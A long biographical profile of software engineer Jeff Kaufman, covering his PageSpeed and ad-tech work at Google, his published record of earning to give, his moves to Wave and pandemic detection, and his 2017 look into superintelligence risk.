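# Jeff Kaufman: from software engineering at Google to pandemic detection at SecureBio

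## Career, blog and engineering work at Google

Jeff Kaufman is a software engineer and blogger in the Boston area. He is Director of Detection at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, where he leads a project that looks for signs of new pandemics in wastewater and nasal swabs. Before that he spent about nine and a half years at Google, where he worked first on software that makes web pages load faster and later on technology for online advertising.

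Kaufman earned a degree in computer science and linguistics at Swarthmore College. From September 2008 to December 2010 he worked at BBN Technologies, a research company, where he wrote tools to check linguistic annotation and helped with research on automatic parsing. He co-authored two releases of OntoNotes, a large body of annotated text. He then built websites for new businesses at the incubator CogoLabs until April 2012, when he joined Google. He left in January 2017 for Wave, a mobile money-transfer company, where he worked until June. He returned to Google that September and stayed until June 2022.

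Kaufman's last day at Google was Friday, 10 June 2022. The following Monday he started at the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a pandemic early-warning project founded at MIT in 2021. The project later moved into SecureBio and became SecureBio Detection in 2026. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that he counted his days at Google while writing his goodbye emails, and that there were 1,752 in his first stint and 1,739 in his second.

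Kaufman repeatedly uses three terms to explain these moves. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate much of it. Direct work means a job that does good through the work itself rather than through donations from the salary. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away half of their income from 2009 to 2022, according to *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), a video profile on the movement's website. On his profile at the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Kaufman describes the 2022 move as a switch from earning to give to direct work.

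### The blog as a source

Kaufman's blog, jefftk.com, goes back to 2004. In August 2026 its index listed 2,587 posts, an average of more than two a week. He writes about programming, effective altruism, parenting, music and contra dancing, a kind of folk dance. He plays in two contra dance bands. In June 2026 his subjects included political donations, home air testing, how to gelatinise starch in an emergency, and job openings for software engineers on his team.

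Some of his blog posts are unusually useful for following his career. He publishes figures that most people keep private, in posts such as *Spending Update 2024* and *Historical Net Worth*. He also explains his reasons when he makes a decision and revisits them later. *Looking Back On Ads* appeared in June 2023, a year after he left Google's advertising business. When he resigned, he posted a fourteen-entry timeline of the decision, from a weekend conversation with friends in late March 2022 to his first day in the new job. It includes the date he gave notice and the other organisations he considered joining. He cross-posts much of his writing, and his posts link to discussions on Facebook, Substack, the EA Forum and LessWrong, which shares many readers with the EA Forum. He invites strangers to argue with him in these public discussions.

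Most of what is known about Kaufman's career comes from Kaufman himself. Mailing lists, code repositories and announcements by other engineers confirm that his projects existed and show what became of them, but they rarely show how much of the work was his. His posts on advertising call for a little more caution because he wrote several of them while he worked at Google, though he labeled them as his personal views.

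### Making web pages faster

Google released mod_pagespeed in 2010 as a free module for Apache, a program that websites use to answer requests from browsers. In *Slides from talk at NGINX summit*, Kaufman (2014) explained why it was needed. A page can feel slow even when the server sends bytes very quickly, because the visitor's wait depends on how many bytes the page contains, how many round trips the browser must make to fetch them, and how much of that it can do in parallel.

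Site owners could improve all of this by hand. They could compress their images and minify their code, which means stripping out the white space. They could tell browsers to keep a file for a year, as long as they changed the file's address whenever they changed its contents. They could also inline small files, pasting them straight into the page, which saved a round trip but left bits of code scattered across the site. PageSpeed did all this automatically as each page left the server, so owners could keep writing pages in the ordinary way.

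In *ngx_pagespeed*, Kaufman (2013) gave the example of a page, index.html, that refers to a script (navbar.js), a stylesheet (site.css) and a picture (cat.jpg). Without PageSpeed, the browser requests the page, reads it and then sends three more requests for these files.

With PageSpeed installed, very little changes the first time a visitor requests the page. PageSpeed finds the three references as the page goes out, but it has no copies of the files and starts fetching them from the server. Waiting for them would delay the visitor by more time than the optimisation could save, so PageSpeed sends the page with its references unchanged and continues fetching in the background.

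By the next request for the page, the copies are ready. The script is only a few lines long, so PageSpeed inlines it to save a round trip. The stylesheet and the picture are bigger, and if they were inlined, the browser could not cache them separately and would have to download them again with every page. PageSpeed instead makes optimised versions of them and gives these new addresses. The stylesheet, for instance, becomes A.site.css.pagespeed.cf.KM5K8SbHQL.css.

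The odd string near the end of that name is a hash, a short code the software computes from the file's contents. If the owner edits the stylesheet, the hash changes the address, and browsers fetch the new version. As long as the address stays the same, so do the contents, so a browser can safely keep its copy for a very long time. Owners don't have to remember to rename the file themselves.

Working on the server also let PageSpeed do things that were impractical by hand. Many sites have one large stylesheet, but each page uses only a few of its rules. PageSpeed could add a small script to a page to report which rules a real browser had applied, then inline only those rules for later visitors. It could also run A/B tests comparing loading times with and without a given optimisation, which was important because techniques such as inlining help most sites but not all.

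### The Nginx port

Sites that ran Nginx, a rival to Apache built for speed, could not use any of this. Kaufman worked on ngx_pagespeed, the port to Nginx. In his design notes, ngx_pagespeed (2012), he described most of it as "glue code, attaching PageSpeed to Nginx", but the two programs were hard to integrate.

Nginx uses an event loop. Its main thread picks up a connection that has something ready, does a small piece of work and moves on to the next. If the thread stops to wait for one page, every other request it is handling waits as well. PageSpeed takes time because it has to parse the page, fetch the files and rewrite them. It also fetches those files from Nginx itself, so if the thread waited for PageSpeed to finish, it could block the requests PageSpeed was waiting on.

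The port therefore runs PageSpeed in a separate thread. When Nginx has a piece of HTML to send, the module passes it to that thread and creates a pipe, a channel with one end for writing and one for reading. Nginx monitors the reading end alongside its other connections, which it continues to serve. Once PageSpeed has output ready, it writes a single byte into the pipe. This triggers the module's code on the main thread, which copies out the rewritten HTML and sends it to the browser.

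Another thread enforces a tight deadline, which limits how long slow fetches can delay the page. If some fetches aren't finished by then, the page goes out with whatever optimisations are complete. In Kaufman's example, only the stylesheet is ready in time, so the visitor receives a page with the new address for site.css and the original references to navbar.js and cat.jpg.

When the browser later requests the rewritten stylesheet, a second part of the module recognises the ".pagespeed." in the address and serves the file from its cache. If the file is no longer in the cache, its name contains enough information for PageSpeed to rebuild it. The notes describe the design as of December 2012 and assume a fix for a known fault in the order in which Nginx called the module's parts. According to a later addition, a new feature had since changed the sequence considerably.

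Kaufman announced the first public version on the Nginx mailing list on 23 January 2013 in *ngx_pagespeed is now alpha* (Kaufman, 2013), thanking Shawn Ligocki, Jan-Willem Maessen, Joshua Marantz, Ben Noordhuis, Maksim Orlovich, Jud Porter, Otto van der Schaaf, Junmin Xiong and Yao Weibin for their help. The beta followed on 25 April, after three months of testing on hundreds of sites. Kaufman announced it on Google's developer blog in *Speed up your sites with PageSpeed for Nginx* (Kaufman, 2013), crediting developers from Google, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and the software company We-Amp, along with individual volunteers.

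The same announcement quoted MaxCDN, a company that delivers web content for other sites, as saying the module had cut its average page load time by 1.57 seconds. The figure is MaxCDN's own and didn't come from a controlled study. The quotation doesn't give the original load time, and Google chose it for a launch post. ZippyKid, a hosting company, reported even larger improvements, with pages up to 75 percent smaller, but it was selling a service built on the module.

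Adoption is better evidence that site owners found PageSpeed useful. In May 2017, four months after Kaufman first left Google, Marantz and van der Schaaf (2017) reported in *Building the PageSpeed Optimization Development Community* that mod_pagespeed had hundreds of thousands of installations, including on about 120 (1.2 percent) of the 10,000 most popular sites. They did not count the Nginx version separately. Google had also built the underlying libraries into its own products, including PageSpeed Insights, a tool for diagnosing slow pages.

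Marantz and van der Schaaf announced that Google was giving up sole control of the project. Google had moved the master copy of the code to GitHub, where outsiders could contribute without a Google employee's involvement, and had begun transferring the project to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Work on the Nginx port eventually stopped, and on 10 April 2025 its owner archived the repository, which leaves the code public but closed to changes.

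### Advertising without third-party cookies

When Kaufman returned in September 2017, he moved to advertising. His résumé lists making ads load and render faster, managing a team of four engineers, and working with the Chrome team on new interfaces for ads. Friends and strangers asked him how he could do such work. He replied in *Why I Work on Ads* (Kaufman, 2021), which defends advertising and explains the technical problem he was working on.

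The problem starts with the third-party cookie, an identifier set by a company other than the site being visited. It lets that company recognise the same browser on many sites. Suppose someone reads a page about cars. The page contains an invisible image hosted by an advertising company, and the browser requests it. The company sends back the image with a cookie, say the number 6735261, and files "cars" under that number. Later the same person visits a site about flowers that carries an image from the same company. The browser sends the number along with its request, and the entry becomes "cars, flowers". When the person opens an unrelated news article with ad space, the browser sends the number again, and the company auctions the space to advertisers who know they are bidding for someone interested in cars.

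The company usually learns more than a person's interests, because it receives the full address of each page. Over time these addresses add up to a detailed history of what the person reads, and the company can combine its records with those of other companies. Apple's Safari began to restrict the practice in 2017 and was blocking all third-party cookies by about 2020. Firefox followed. In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years, once it had replacements that satisfied users, publishers and advertisers. It called the programme to develop them the Privacy Sandbox.

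TURTLEDOVE, one of the proposed replacements, would keep the list of a user's interests in the browser. A car site, for example, would ask the browser to remember that the user was interested in cars. When the user later visited a page with space for an ad, the browser would run the auction on the user's own device and display the winner. WICG, a group that incubates proposals for the web, lists the project's aims on its *TURTLEDOVE* page. Advertisers would be able to show an ad based on a person's interest but not to connect that interest to the person's identity or to the page they were viewing. The sites a person visited would not be able to learn the person's ad interests.

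Kaufman approached the proposal from the perspective of the people who would have to use it. He did not invent the proposal or work on Chrome. By his account, he worked out how ads could run on TURTLEDOVE, helped build an open-source version in ordinary JavaScript for testing and experiments, and suggested improvements, linking to six of them in the project's public issue list.

Chrome's engineers built a simplified first version called FLEDGE. When an early prototype appeared, Kaufman (2021) published a demonstration with two web pages in *Testing the FLEDGE Prototype*. When a user opened the auction page first, it reported no winner because the browser belonged to no interest groups. Opening the second page added the browser to one, and the auction page then showed an ad when the user returned to it. He also reported problems, such as names spelled differently in the specification and the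 software. The WICG page credits the FLEDGE design to many proposals and discussions, and it is hard to tell from outside how much his suggestions shaped it.

### What became of the Privacy Sandbox

FLEDGE, renamed Protected Audience, reached Chrome's general users in 2023, the year after Kaufman left, but Google never removed the cookies it was meant to replace. According to *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026), Google postponed the phase-out to 2024 and restricted the cookies for 1 percent of Chrome users that January. In July 2024 it abandoned the phase-out and planned to ask users to choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped that plan too.

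On 17 October 2025, Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, including Protected Audience. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) cited low adoption and industry feedback on the tools' expected value. Three weeks later, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the Chrome engineer Paul Jensen (2025) made the case for removing Protected Audience. He reported that requests to add browsers to interest groups had fallen almost a hundredfold since Google decided to keep third-party cookies, and that virtually none of the auctions still running had a winner.

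Beugin and colleagues found that use of most of the Sandbox tools had levelled off before Google postponed the phase-out of cookies, while the threat to cookies still looked real. The survival of cookies therefore doesn't fully explain why the replacement failed, though advertisers had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old method worked, and Jensen's figures fit that explanation. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, also point to several studies in which researchers found ways to leak information about users through Protected Audience, or to build lasting identifiers from it, so moving the auction into the browser evidently didn't guarantee the privacy that the design promised.

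The removal has been slow. Google first planned it for Chrome 150, and in June 2026 Jensen proposed deleting the working code in Chrome 152 and leaving a stub so that old pages would not break. Google's release notes for the next version, *Chrome 153* (2026), dated 8 September, still list the removal as planned. Grib and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that 75 percent still used ordinary third-party cookies. Safari and Firefox restrict these cookies by default, but Chrome users mostly have to turn the restrictions on themselves.

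## Earning to give: the record and the objections

Kaufman set out his case for earning to give in the year he joined Google. *Earning to Give* (Kaufman, 2012) describes working as a programmer and giving the money to charities recommended by GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good with each donation. *History of "Earning to Give"* (Kaufman, 2012) traces the idea to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, the oldest version Kaufman could find.

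The argument for earning to give has three premises: that donations to well-chosen charities do a great deal of good, that a well-paid job lets a person donate much more, and that the job itself does no serious harm. Someone who accepts them still has to ask whether they could achieve more by working on the problem directly. Kaufman thinks donating was a good default in effective altruism's early years, when important work was badly short of money. In *AMA Earning to Give*, a question-and-answer session he held after leaving Google, he said that this changed when the foundation Good Ventures and its partner Open Philanthropy began funding such work on a large scale. He thinks the movement should have stopped presenting giving as its core by 2015, but that it later moved too far in the other direction.

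Kaufman's own career supports the premise about pay. His income more than doubled when he left a start-up for Google in 2012, and he called the move the best decision he made for his giving. Earning to give also made him a tougher negotiator. He said he could never have told a manager with a straight face that $400,000 was too little for himself, but he could say it was below the market rate and that he worked to donate. He had considered founding a company in 2011 but wasn't willing to devote his life to it.

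Few people can follow Kaufman's example. In *The Privilege of Earning To Give*, Kaufman (2015) credited his earning power partly to his race and gender, and to parents who could afford good schools and a computer in the 1980s. Even among people who could follow his example, few do. A colleague at Google's parent company, Alphabet, recalled that Kaufman and two or three others supplied most of the money that effective altruists there put into the annual matching campaigns.

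### The ledger

Kaufman and Wise publish their income and every gift they make. These are some of the yearly figures from Kaufman, in *Donations*:

| Year | Joint income | Donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% |
| 2011 | $63,500 | $0 | 0% |
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 50% |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% |

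The couple donated about $2.41 million from 2008 to 2025, just under half of their income over those years. They gave more than half of that from 2018 to 2022, when Kaufman's pay at Google was highest.

In 2009, the couple planned to give away all of Wise's salary and half of Kaufman's, but they forgot to allow for taxes and managed 32 percent. They gave nothing in 2011, while Wise was training as a social worker, and 41 percent in 2013. Accounts of the couple often describe them as giving half from the start. Swarthmore College's *Listen*, which introduces a recording of a talk by Kaufman, dates the practice to 2009.

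The couple adopted a fixed target of half their income in 2014. In *Giving Half*, Kaufman (2014) wrote that he had wanted to give half in 2009 but had been "pushing [himself] too hard". By 2014 the couple had different rules for different parts of their income, and he wanted something simpler. He left his formal pledge at 30 percent because he expected programmers' wages to fall eventually. From 2014 to 2024 the couple gave between 47 and 54 percent every year. They gave 48 percent over the whole period from 2009 to 2022, so the statement that they gave half in those years is nearly right overall but wrong for several of the early years.

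Press reports offer a limited check on these numbers. CBS News' *Family Gives Away Half Their Income To Help Others* reported that the couple earned about $250,000 and donated more than $128,000 in the previous year. These figures match the ledger for 2014, but they presumably came from the couple themselves.

Kaufman lists some items without adding them to the totals. These include money from other people, such as employer matches and a $34,081 match from Facebook in 2021. They also include political gifts, which came to $29,200 in 2025, and $61,000 of salary that he gave up that year. He also does not count the pay he lost by leaving Google.

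### Where the money went

All the donations counted from 2008 to 2010, about $75,000, went to Oxfam America. Kaufman regrets some of this. He already knew and liked GiveWell's work by 2010, and he said in the AMA that he should have been able to do better than continue with Oxfam.

When the couple resumed giving in 2012, they followed GiveWell's recommendations. Much of the money went to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and later to the Malaria Consortium, to fund preventive medicine for children during the malaria season. The couple also supported organisations that build the EA movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the AMA, Kaufman put their giving at $2.1 million, split about evenly between global poverty and the movement. Their 2021 donations were $200,000 to GiveWell's fund and $200,000 to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure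 Fund.

The evidence that these donations did great good is uneven. Researchers can compare malaria deaths among children with and without bed nets, but nobody can make that kind of comparison for a movement. The effects of the gift Kaufman is proudest of, $21,053 to the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours in November 2012, are especially hard to measure.

His later giving moved further in this direction. In 2023 and 2024 the largest share went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in the US government. The 2025 total consists of three payments. Two of $50,156 each went to the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety legislation, and to the American Security Fund, about which the ledger gives no detail. The couple divided the remaining $42,172 equally among four recipients:

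- GiveWell's All Grants Fund
- the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI
- the Civic AI Security Program, which demonstrates AI's dangers to officials and the public
- The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which campaigns on AI risk

Even without the American Security Fund, 57 percent of the year's total went to groups concerned with AI. Global health received about 7 percent.

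### The salary cuts

Kaufman also tried giving by taking a lower salary. In *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, Kaufman (2025) wrote that he had reviewed the couple's finances and found them $9,000 richer, after inflation, than when he left Google, although they were still giving away half of a much smaller income. He asked SecureBio to cut his salary by $15,000 a year, or 10 percent. This is more efficient than donating part of a salary back to the employer, since workers pay payroll tax on wages they donate but not on wages they never receive. He was also asking other people to fund the project and liked the idea of contributing himself.

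He did not want the practice to become a norm. He thought people should be able to choose where their money goes, and that the organisation best suited to someone's skills often isn't the one that can do the most with extra money. He also worried that junior staff would feel pressured to take pay cuts they couldn't afford.

In August 2025, after his pay had risen and Wise's employer had stopped supporting voluntary salary cuts, he increased his own reduction to $135,000 a year, about three-quarters of his salary. He ended the arrangement in March 2026, after giving up $83,500 in total, because he wanted more choice over where the money went. Limited choice was the first drawback he had listed when he began.

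### Giving 81 percent

By then Kaufman had decided that money was worth more now than it would be later. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), he pointed out that many employees of the AI company Anthropic share the outlook of effective altruists and might soon be rich. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone plans to give it $100,000 in each year. Moving the second $100,000 forward raises this year's funding by 9 percent, whereas leaving it for next year raises that year's by only 1 percent. The early money also gives the charity time to grow before the larger sums arrive.

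When Kaufman wrote this, in December 2025, a prediction market he cited gave June 2027 as the median date for Anthropic to list its shares. He acknowledged that the company could fail, or that its employees might wait a long time before they could sell much of their stock. His argument also depends on those employees funding the causes he cares about, and he conceded that they might prefer others.

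In May 2026 he gave a more urgent reason, arguing in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) that very powerful AI is coming quickly and that this is a critical period for keeping its arrival from being disastrous. He and Wise had therefore drawn on savings to donate 81 percent of their 2025 income.

He estimated about a 55 percent chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mainly because of AI. He split this into 10 percent for futures in which neither he nor his readers are alive, 10 percent for futures so good that nobody needs him to work on biosecurity, and 35 percent for strange futures that are neither fatal nor clearly good. He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Two years earlier he had given only about a 10 percent chance that AI, war or some other upheaval would make everything strange by 2026.

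One objection is that the couple may need the money in old age. Kaufman replied that long-term savings would be mostly useless if AI went very badly and unnecessary if it went very well. The savings would help them only if the world stayed financially normal, which he thought increasingly unlikely. He also decided they should stop contributing to their retirement accounts.

In this reply, Kaufman said little about the strange futures, although he gave them more weight than the very good and very bad ones combined. Savings might matter a great deal in some of them. He acknowledged the risk of a bad but survivable future, though he doubted that moderately higher savings would make much difference there.

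His stronger answer is that the couple have enough money to absorb a mistake. If they paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million, and with rent from their tenants he estimated an income of roughly $100,000 a year before tax. Their net worth had risen by 18 percent after inflation in the previous year because of stock returns on their retirement savings, even though they drew down other savings to donate. A reader with far smaller savings said the post made them slightly anxious. Kaufman's argument depends on the couple's wealth, so it gives such a reader little reason to copy him.

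The 81 percent figure also depends on how he measures income. He uses adjusted gross income from US tax returns, which excludes pre-tax retirement contributions. The couple were making about $4,300 a month in these contributions in 2025. With them added back, the share would be about 62 percent, still well above the half they usually give.

### Political gifts

In October 2025 the couple gave $14,000 each to Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, who were running for Congress. Both were among the leading legislative supporters of AI safety, according to *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, a LessWrong appeal. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman (2026) concluded the following June that political gifts should become his main form of giving. Charities cannot legally fund candidates, and neither can donor-advised funds, where many wealthy people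 keep money set aside for charity. The law also caps each person's gift to a candidate, so a rich donor can give a candidate no more than Kaufman can. Kaufman thought these limits left a gap that his money was unusually well suited to fill.

Ian Turner, a commenter on the post, objected that donors can check GiveWell's reasoning, but political advisers have to keep much of their best information private. Kaufman follows the recommendations of a working group run by Eric Neyman, and Turner saw no way for an outsider to check the group's work. Kaufman answered that evaluation is hard everywhere, including in his own decision to stay at SecureBio. His answer doesn't really address Turner's point, which was about how a donor chooses whom to trust.

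Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher later that month, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. Another commenter, Manuel Allgaier, put the result at 39 percent to 35 and the outside spending at $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him. One defeat is weak evidence about the strategy, since Kaufman had noted that a prediction market gave Bores only a 42 percent chance. Kaufman had mixed feelings about the change and found it "kind of depressing" to move further from helping the world's poorest people, who would clearly benefit from his money.

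### The argument over advertising

Most of the money in the ledger came from Google, where Kaufman worked in advertising from late 2017. In *Value of Working in Ads?*, Kaufman (2019) accepted that nobody should take a seriously harmful job to donate a bit more. He worked on AdSense and Ad Manager, which help websites sell space to advertisers. He judged the business good on balance because advertising paid for most websites, so anyone could read them and people who couldn't afford to write for nothing could still publish. He conceded that ads can be annoying, slow pages down and persuade people to spend money foolishly. He found tracking "a bit creepy" but preferred it to more obtrusive ads.

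He also thought his own project made ads better. An ordinary ad runs its own code on the page, which can freeze the page or let a malicious advertiser attack the reader. He was helping to build a system in which an ad would only list the functions to run, such as reporting when it appeared on screen, and shared software would run them. He didn't count this work towards the good he did, but he also didn't think it caused harm that his donations had to offset.

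In his 2021 defence of the job, Kaufman compared ads with paywalls at greater length. Readers can follow a link to an ad-supported article without stopping to subscribe. Subscriptions are also regressive, because $220 a year for a newspaper is a much heavier burden on someone who earns $10,000 than on someone who earns $100,000. Bundling many sites into one subscription would reduce the friction enough only if there were just a few large bundles, and the companies that ran them would have enormous power. Very small payments for each article might avoid this, but people had been trying to make them work for more than 25 years. Kaufman expected his work on privacy to deal with the worst feature of ads. Google has since retired most of the technology from that work, so this part of his defence looks weaker now.

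Readers on LessWrong raised objections that the comparison with paywalls doesn't answer. One cited 2017 reporting on deceptive marketing by addiction treatment centres, which paid Google up to $230 a click. The reader argued that Google's sales staff had courted the industry and that the company acted only after the story became public. That case involved search advertising, a different part of the business from Kaufman's, but both have the same problem if targeting helps a dishonest seller find a victim, and paying a website doesn't make up for that harm.

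Others objected to advertising's effect on websites. A site funded by ads earns more the longer its readers stay, which rewards misleading headlines and outrage. A subscription site's income depends less on how long people stay. Several commenters called advertising manipulation. Kaufman asked one of them whether it would be wrong to advertise a contra dance to people who would enjoy it but had never heard of it. The example shows that some ads help the people who see them, but not how common such ads are, and neither side offered an estimate.

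Critics also told Kaufman that he was bound to defend the industry that paid him. A year after he left, he addressed this criticism in *Looking Back On Ads* (Kaufman, 2023). With his salary no longer at stake, he still preferred ads to paywalls, but he acknowledged that each site with flashing, noisy ads makes the web worse for all the others, and that readers have little power to stop it. The post is some evidence against bias, though a person who has publicly defended a career has reasons other than pay to keep defending it.

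Kaufman had come to think it would be better if Google did not own the business that places ads on other companies' websites. As the maker of a browser and a search engine, Google could push for a better web, but because it also sells ads, any serious attempt looks like a ploy to hurt its competitors. He believed his colleagues had acted for the right reasons, but outsiders couldn't verify this, and the care his colleagues took over competition slowed their work enormously. A separate company would have less of a reputation to protect, which he saw as an argument against a split, but a weaker one.

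While at Google, Kaufman had privately wanted the company to stay whole. He attributed this to being too close to the engineering, which made him too aware of how painful a separation would be. This bias also came from his job, though it was different from the one his critics alleged.

A federal court later found that Google held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the court found Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange to its publisher ad server, the product line Kaufman had worked on, and that its policies had led to publishers being overcharged. This weakens Kaufman's defence, which rested on the money that ads bring to publishers, because it means publishers received less from Google's system than they should have. It doesn't show that the web would be better off with paywalls.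 The Justice Department and 17 states asked the court to make Google sell both products. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused and ordered changes to Google's conduct instead (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026), so the separation Kaufman had come to favour did not happen.

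## From donating to direct work: the decisions of 2017 and 2022

Kaufman has given up earning to give twice, in 2017 for Wave and in 2022 for the NAO, the pandemic early-warning project.

Kaufman explained the first move in *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* (Kaufman, 2017). He had donated more than half a million dollars while at Google, but he thought he could do more good by building a mobile money system in a low-income country. The new job paid about half as much, not counting stock options. He planned to give 30 percent of his income instead of 50, or roughly $50,000 a year instead of $150,000.

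### The Wave estimate

Mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone. In poorer countries, the best way to get money to another city was often to send cash on a bus. The phone company Safaricom launched the mobile money service M-Pesa in Kenya in 2007. In *Estimating the Value of Mobile Money* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman tried to work out how much good it had done.

Kaufman started from a study by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack, who compared areas of Kenya with and without nearby M-Pesa agents in the service's early years. Access appeared to raise the logarithm of consumption per person by 0.012, equivalent to a rise in consumption of about 1.2 percent. He used the logarithm because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more.

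He compared this with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. Its recipients lived on $238 a year and received $288 each on average, a log increase of 0.79, or 66 times the effect of M-Pesa. Getting $288 to someone cost about $360, so bringing mobile money to one person a year sooner was worth about as much as a $5.45 donation to GiveDirectly ($360 divided by 66). For Ethiopia's 94 million people, a year's head start was worth roughly $500 million in donations to GiveDirectly, or $105 million in donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell considered about five times as cost-effective.

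To estimate the value of his job at Wave, Kaufman assumed that he would spend his first three years there on the project and that his share of the result would be roughly one divided by the number of employees. He also assumed that Wave would bring mobile money to a large low-income country one year sooner, with a 50 percent chance of failure. He still estimated that the job was worth over twice as much as the donations he could make from Google.

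He published only the result, but figures from the time roughly reproduce it. The country was Ethiopia, and half of $105 million is $52.5 million. A commenter on the mobile money post had counted at least 44 staff on Wave's website, and dividing $52.5 million by 44 gives about $1.2 million per person. Three years of donations at $150,000 a year come to $450,000, so the estimate for the job is about 2.7 times the amount donated.

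Small changes in the assumptions change this answer a lot. In the same discussion, Kaufman guessed that the whole project would take about 40 person-years. If three of those were his, the factor rises to nearly nine. Both versions credit him with an average share of the team's success, but an extra engineer may speed up a project by much less than the average. Kaufman admitted that his marginal impact was awkward to estimate.

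The value of mobile money was also uncertain. Two errors in the first version of Kaufman's post had changed its result by factors of 2.3 and 1.5. Two days before he announced his move, he added a correction from Suri. The 0.012 was the effect of one additional agent within a kilometre, and people already had about nine on average. This implied that M-Pesa had done at least nine times as much good as he had estimated, and he wondered whether it could have made Kenya that much richer.

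The commenter who had counted Wave's staff thought the project was more likely to fail than Kaufman had estimated. M-Pesa had expanded to several countries, but only Kenya had more than ten million subscribers, and the commenter put the chance of another success on that scale below one in ten. Kaufman replied that Wave was already starting to operate in the country and doing well. He privately thought its chances were much better than even, but had lowered his estimate to 50 percent. He knew more about Wave than the commenter did, but he was also judging a company he had decided to join.

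### The layoff and the alternatives

Wave laid Kaufman off on 19 June 2017, about five months after he joined. In *What's Next?* (Kaufman, 2017), he wrote that the company had found too many drawbacks in having engineers in the United States build a system for East Africa, and that he wasn't willing to move there. The Ethiopian project failed, which is only weak evidence against a 50 percent estimate. But Kaufman had also counted on three years of work, and he didn't separately account for the chance of losing the job because of where he lived.

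Wave succeeded elsewhere, launching its app in Senegal that November, according to Y Combinator's *Mobile money app for Africa*. By February 2022 it was the largest mobile money provider there, and its chief technology officer, Ben Kuhn, estimated that it saved people in Senegal more than $200 million a year, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. Kuhn had an incentive to give a high figure. Still, Wave's growth supports Kaufman's belief that mobile money was worth building, though it doesn't show what he achieved in his five months there.

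Kaufman now had to choose again, and he set four constraints. He needed to earn some money. He wanted to stay in Boston, where he had friends, relatives and several communities. He wanted to work about 45 hours a week to leave time for his children and music. He also wanted to work alongside colleagues in person, because remote work made him lonely. He had waited to join Wave until three other engineers were working from Boston.

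His default was to return to a well-paid programming job. He thought he would be good at starting an organisation, but disliked the uncertainty and the difficulty of limiting his hours. Jobs at EA organisations would mostly have been remote. He could look for an engineering job in machine learning or start a PhD, but he was less convinced about the risks from AI than many people he respected. Boston had a strong biotech industry, but he expected that a software engineer would mainly support biologists with PhDs and have little say on safety. In the 2026 video profile *Jeff Kaufman*, he recalled that he had also considered working on pandemics in 2017 but concluded, after talking to some people, that there wasn't much he could do.

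### The Superintelligence Risk Project

Before choosing, Kaufman spent most of July 2017 investigating the risk from smarter-than-human AI. Many effective altruists thought this risk should be a priority, but most machine-learning researchers did not think it was useful to work on yet. He was close to both groups and wanted to know why they disagreed. In *Looking into AI Risk* (Kaufman, 2017), he wrote that if he remained unconvinced, he might persuade effective altruists to stop steering so many people into work on AI risk, and that if he changed his mind, he might persuade his friends in machine learning and perhaps find a job working on the risk himself.

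On 3 July 2017, Kaufman announced in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (Kaufman, 2017) that he would spend about a month looking into the risk from superintelligence. He began by reading. Everything on his original list except an essay by Maciej Ceglowski was by people who thought the risk should be a priority. He asked readers to suggest machine-learning experts who disagreed with that view.

Kaufman spoke with researchers on several sides, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety; Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy; and Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University. He thanked 15 people by name and several others anonymously. Interviewees could have no write-up, an anonymous one, or one under their own name, and could change their minds even after he had written a draft. One interviewee worked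 through a draft with him until it was accurate, then decided not to publish it in any form.

In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (Kaufman, 2017), he described three main views on preparing for human-level AI. Most machine-learning researchers thought it was too distant to prepare for usefully. Others, especially people trying to build it, thought it made sense to make existing systems safer, because human-level AI might resemble them or lessons from them would carry over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wanted to develop a theory of intelligence and decision-making first.

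As Kaufman understood it from Dewey, the case for MIRI's approach is that people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it is capable enough, and that even small mistakes in its design could be catastrophic. Designers who don't understand how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes. Littman objected that researchers who never test their ideas on real systems can't tell whether they are making progress, and so probably aren't. Kaufman was also sceptical, mostly because he had read many academic computer science papers and doubted that theory often moves engineering forward.

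He was more sympathetic to improving existing systems in ways that favour safety. Researchers could, for instance, train a system to learn its goals from people instead of writing the goals by hand, or build tools that show how a network represents concepts. This work would be directly useful if human-level AI was close. If it was far away, early work might lay foundations, but the research would get easier with time, and Kaufman leaned towards waiting.

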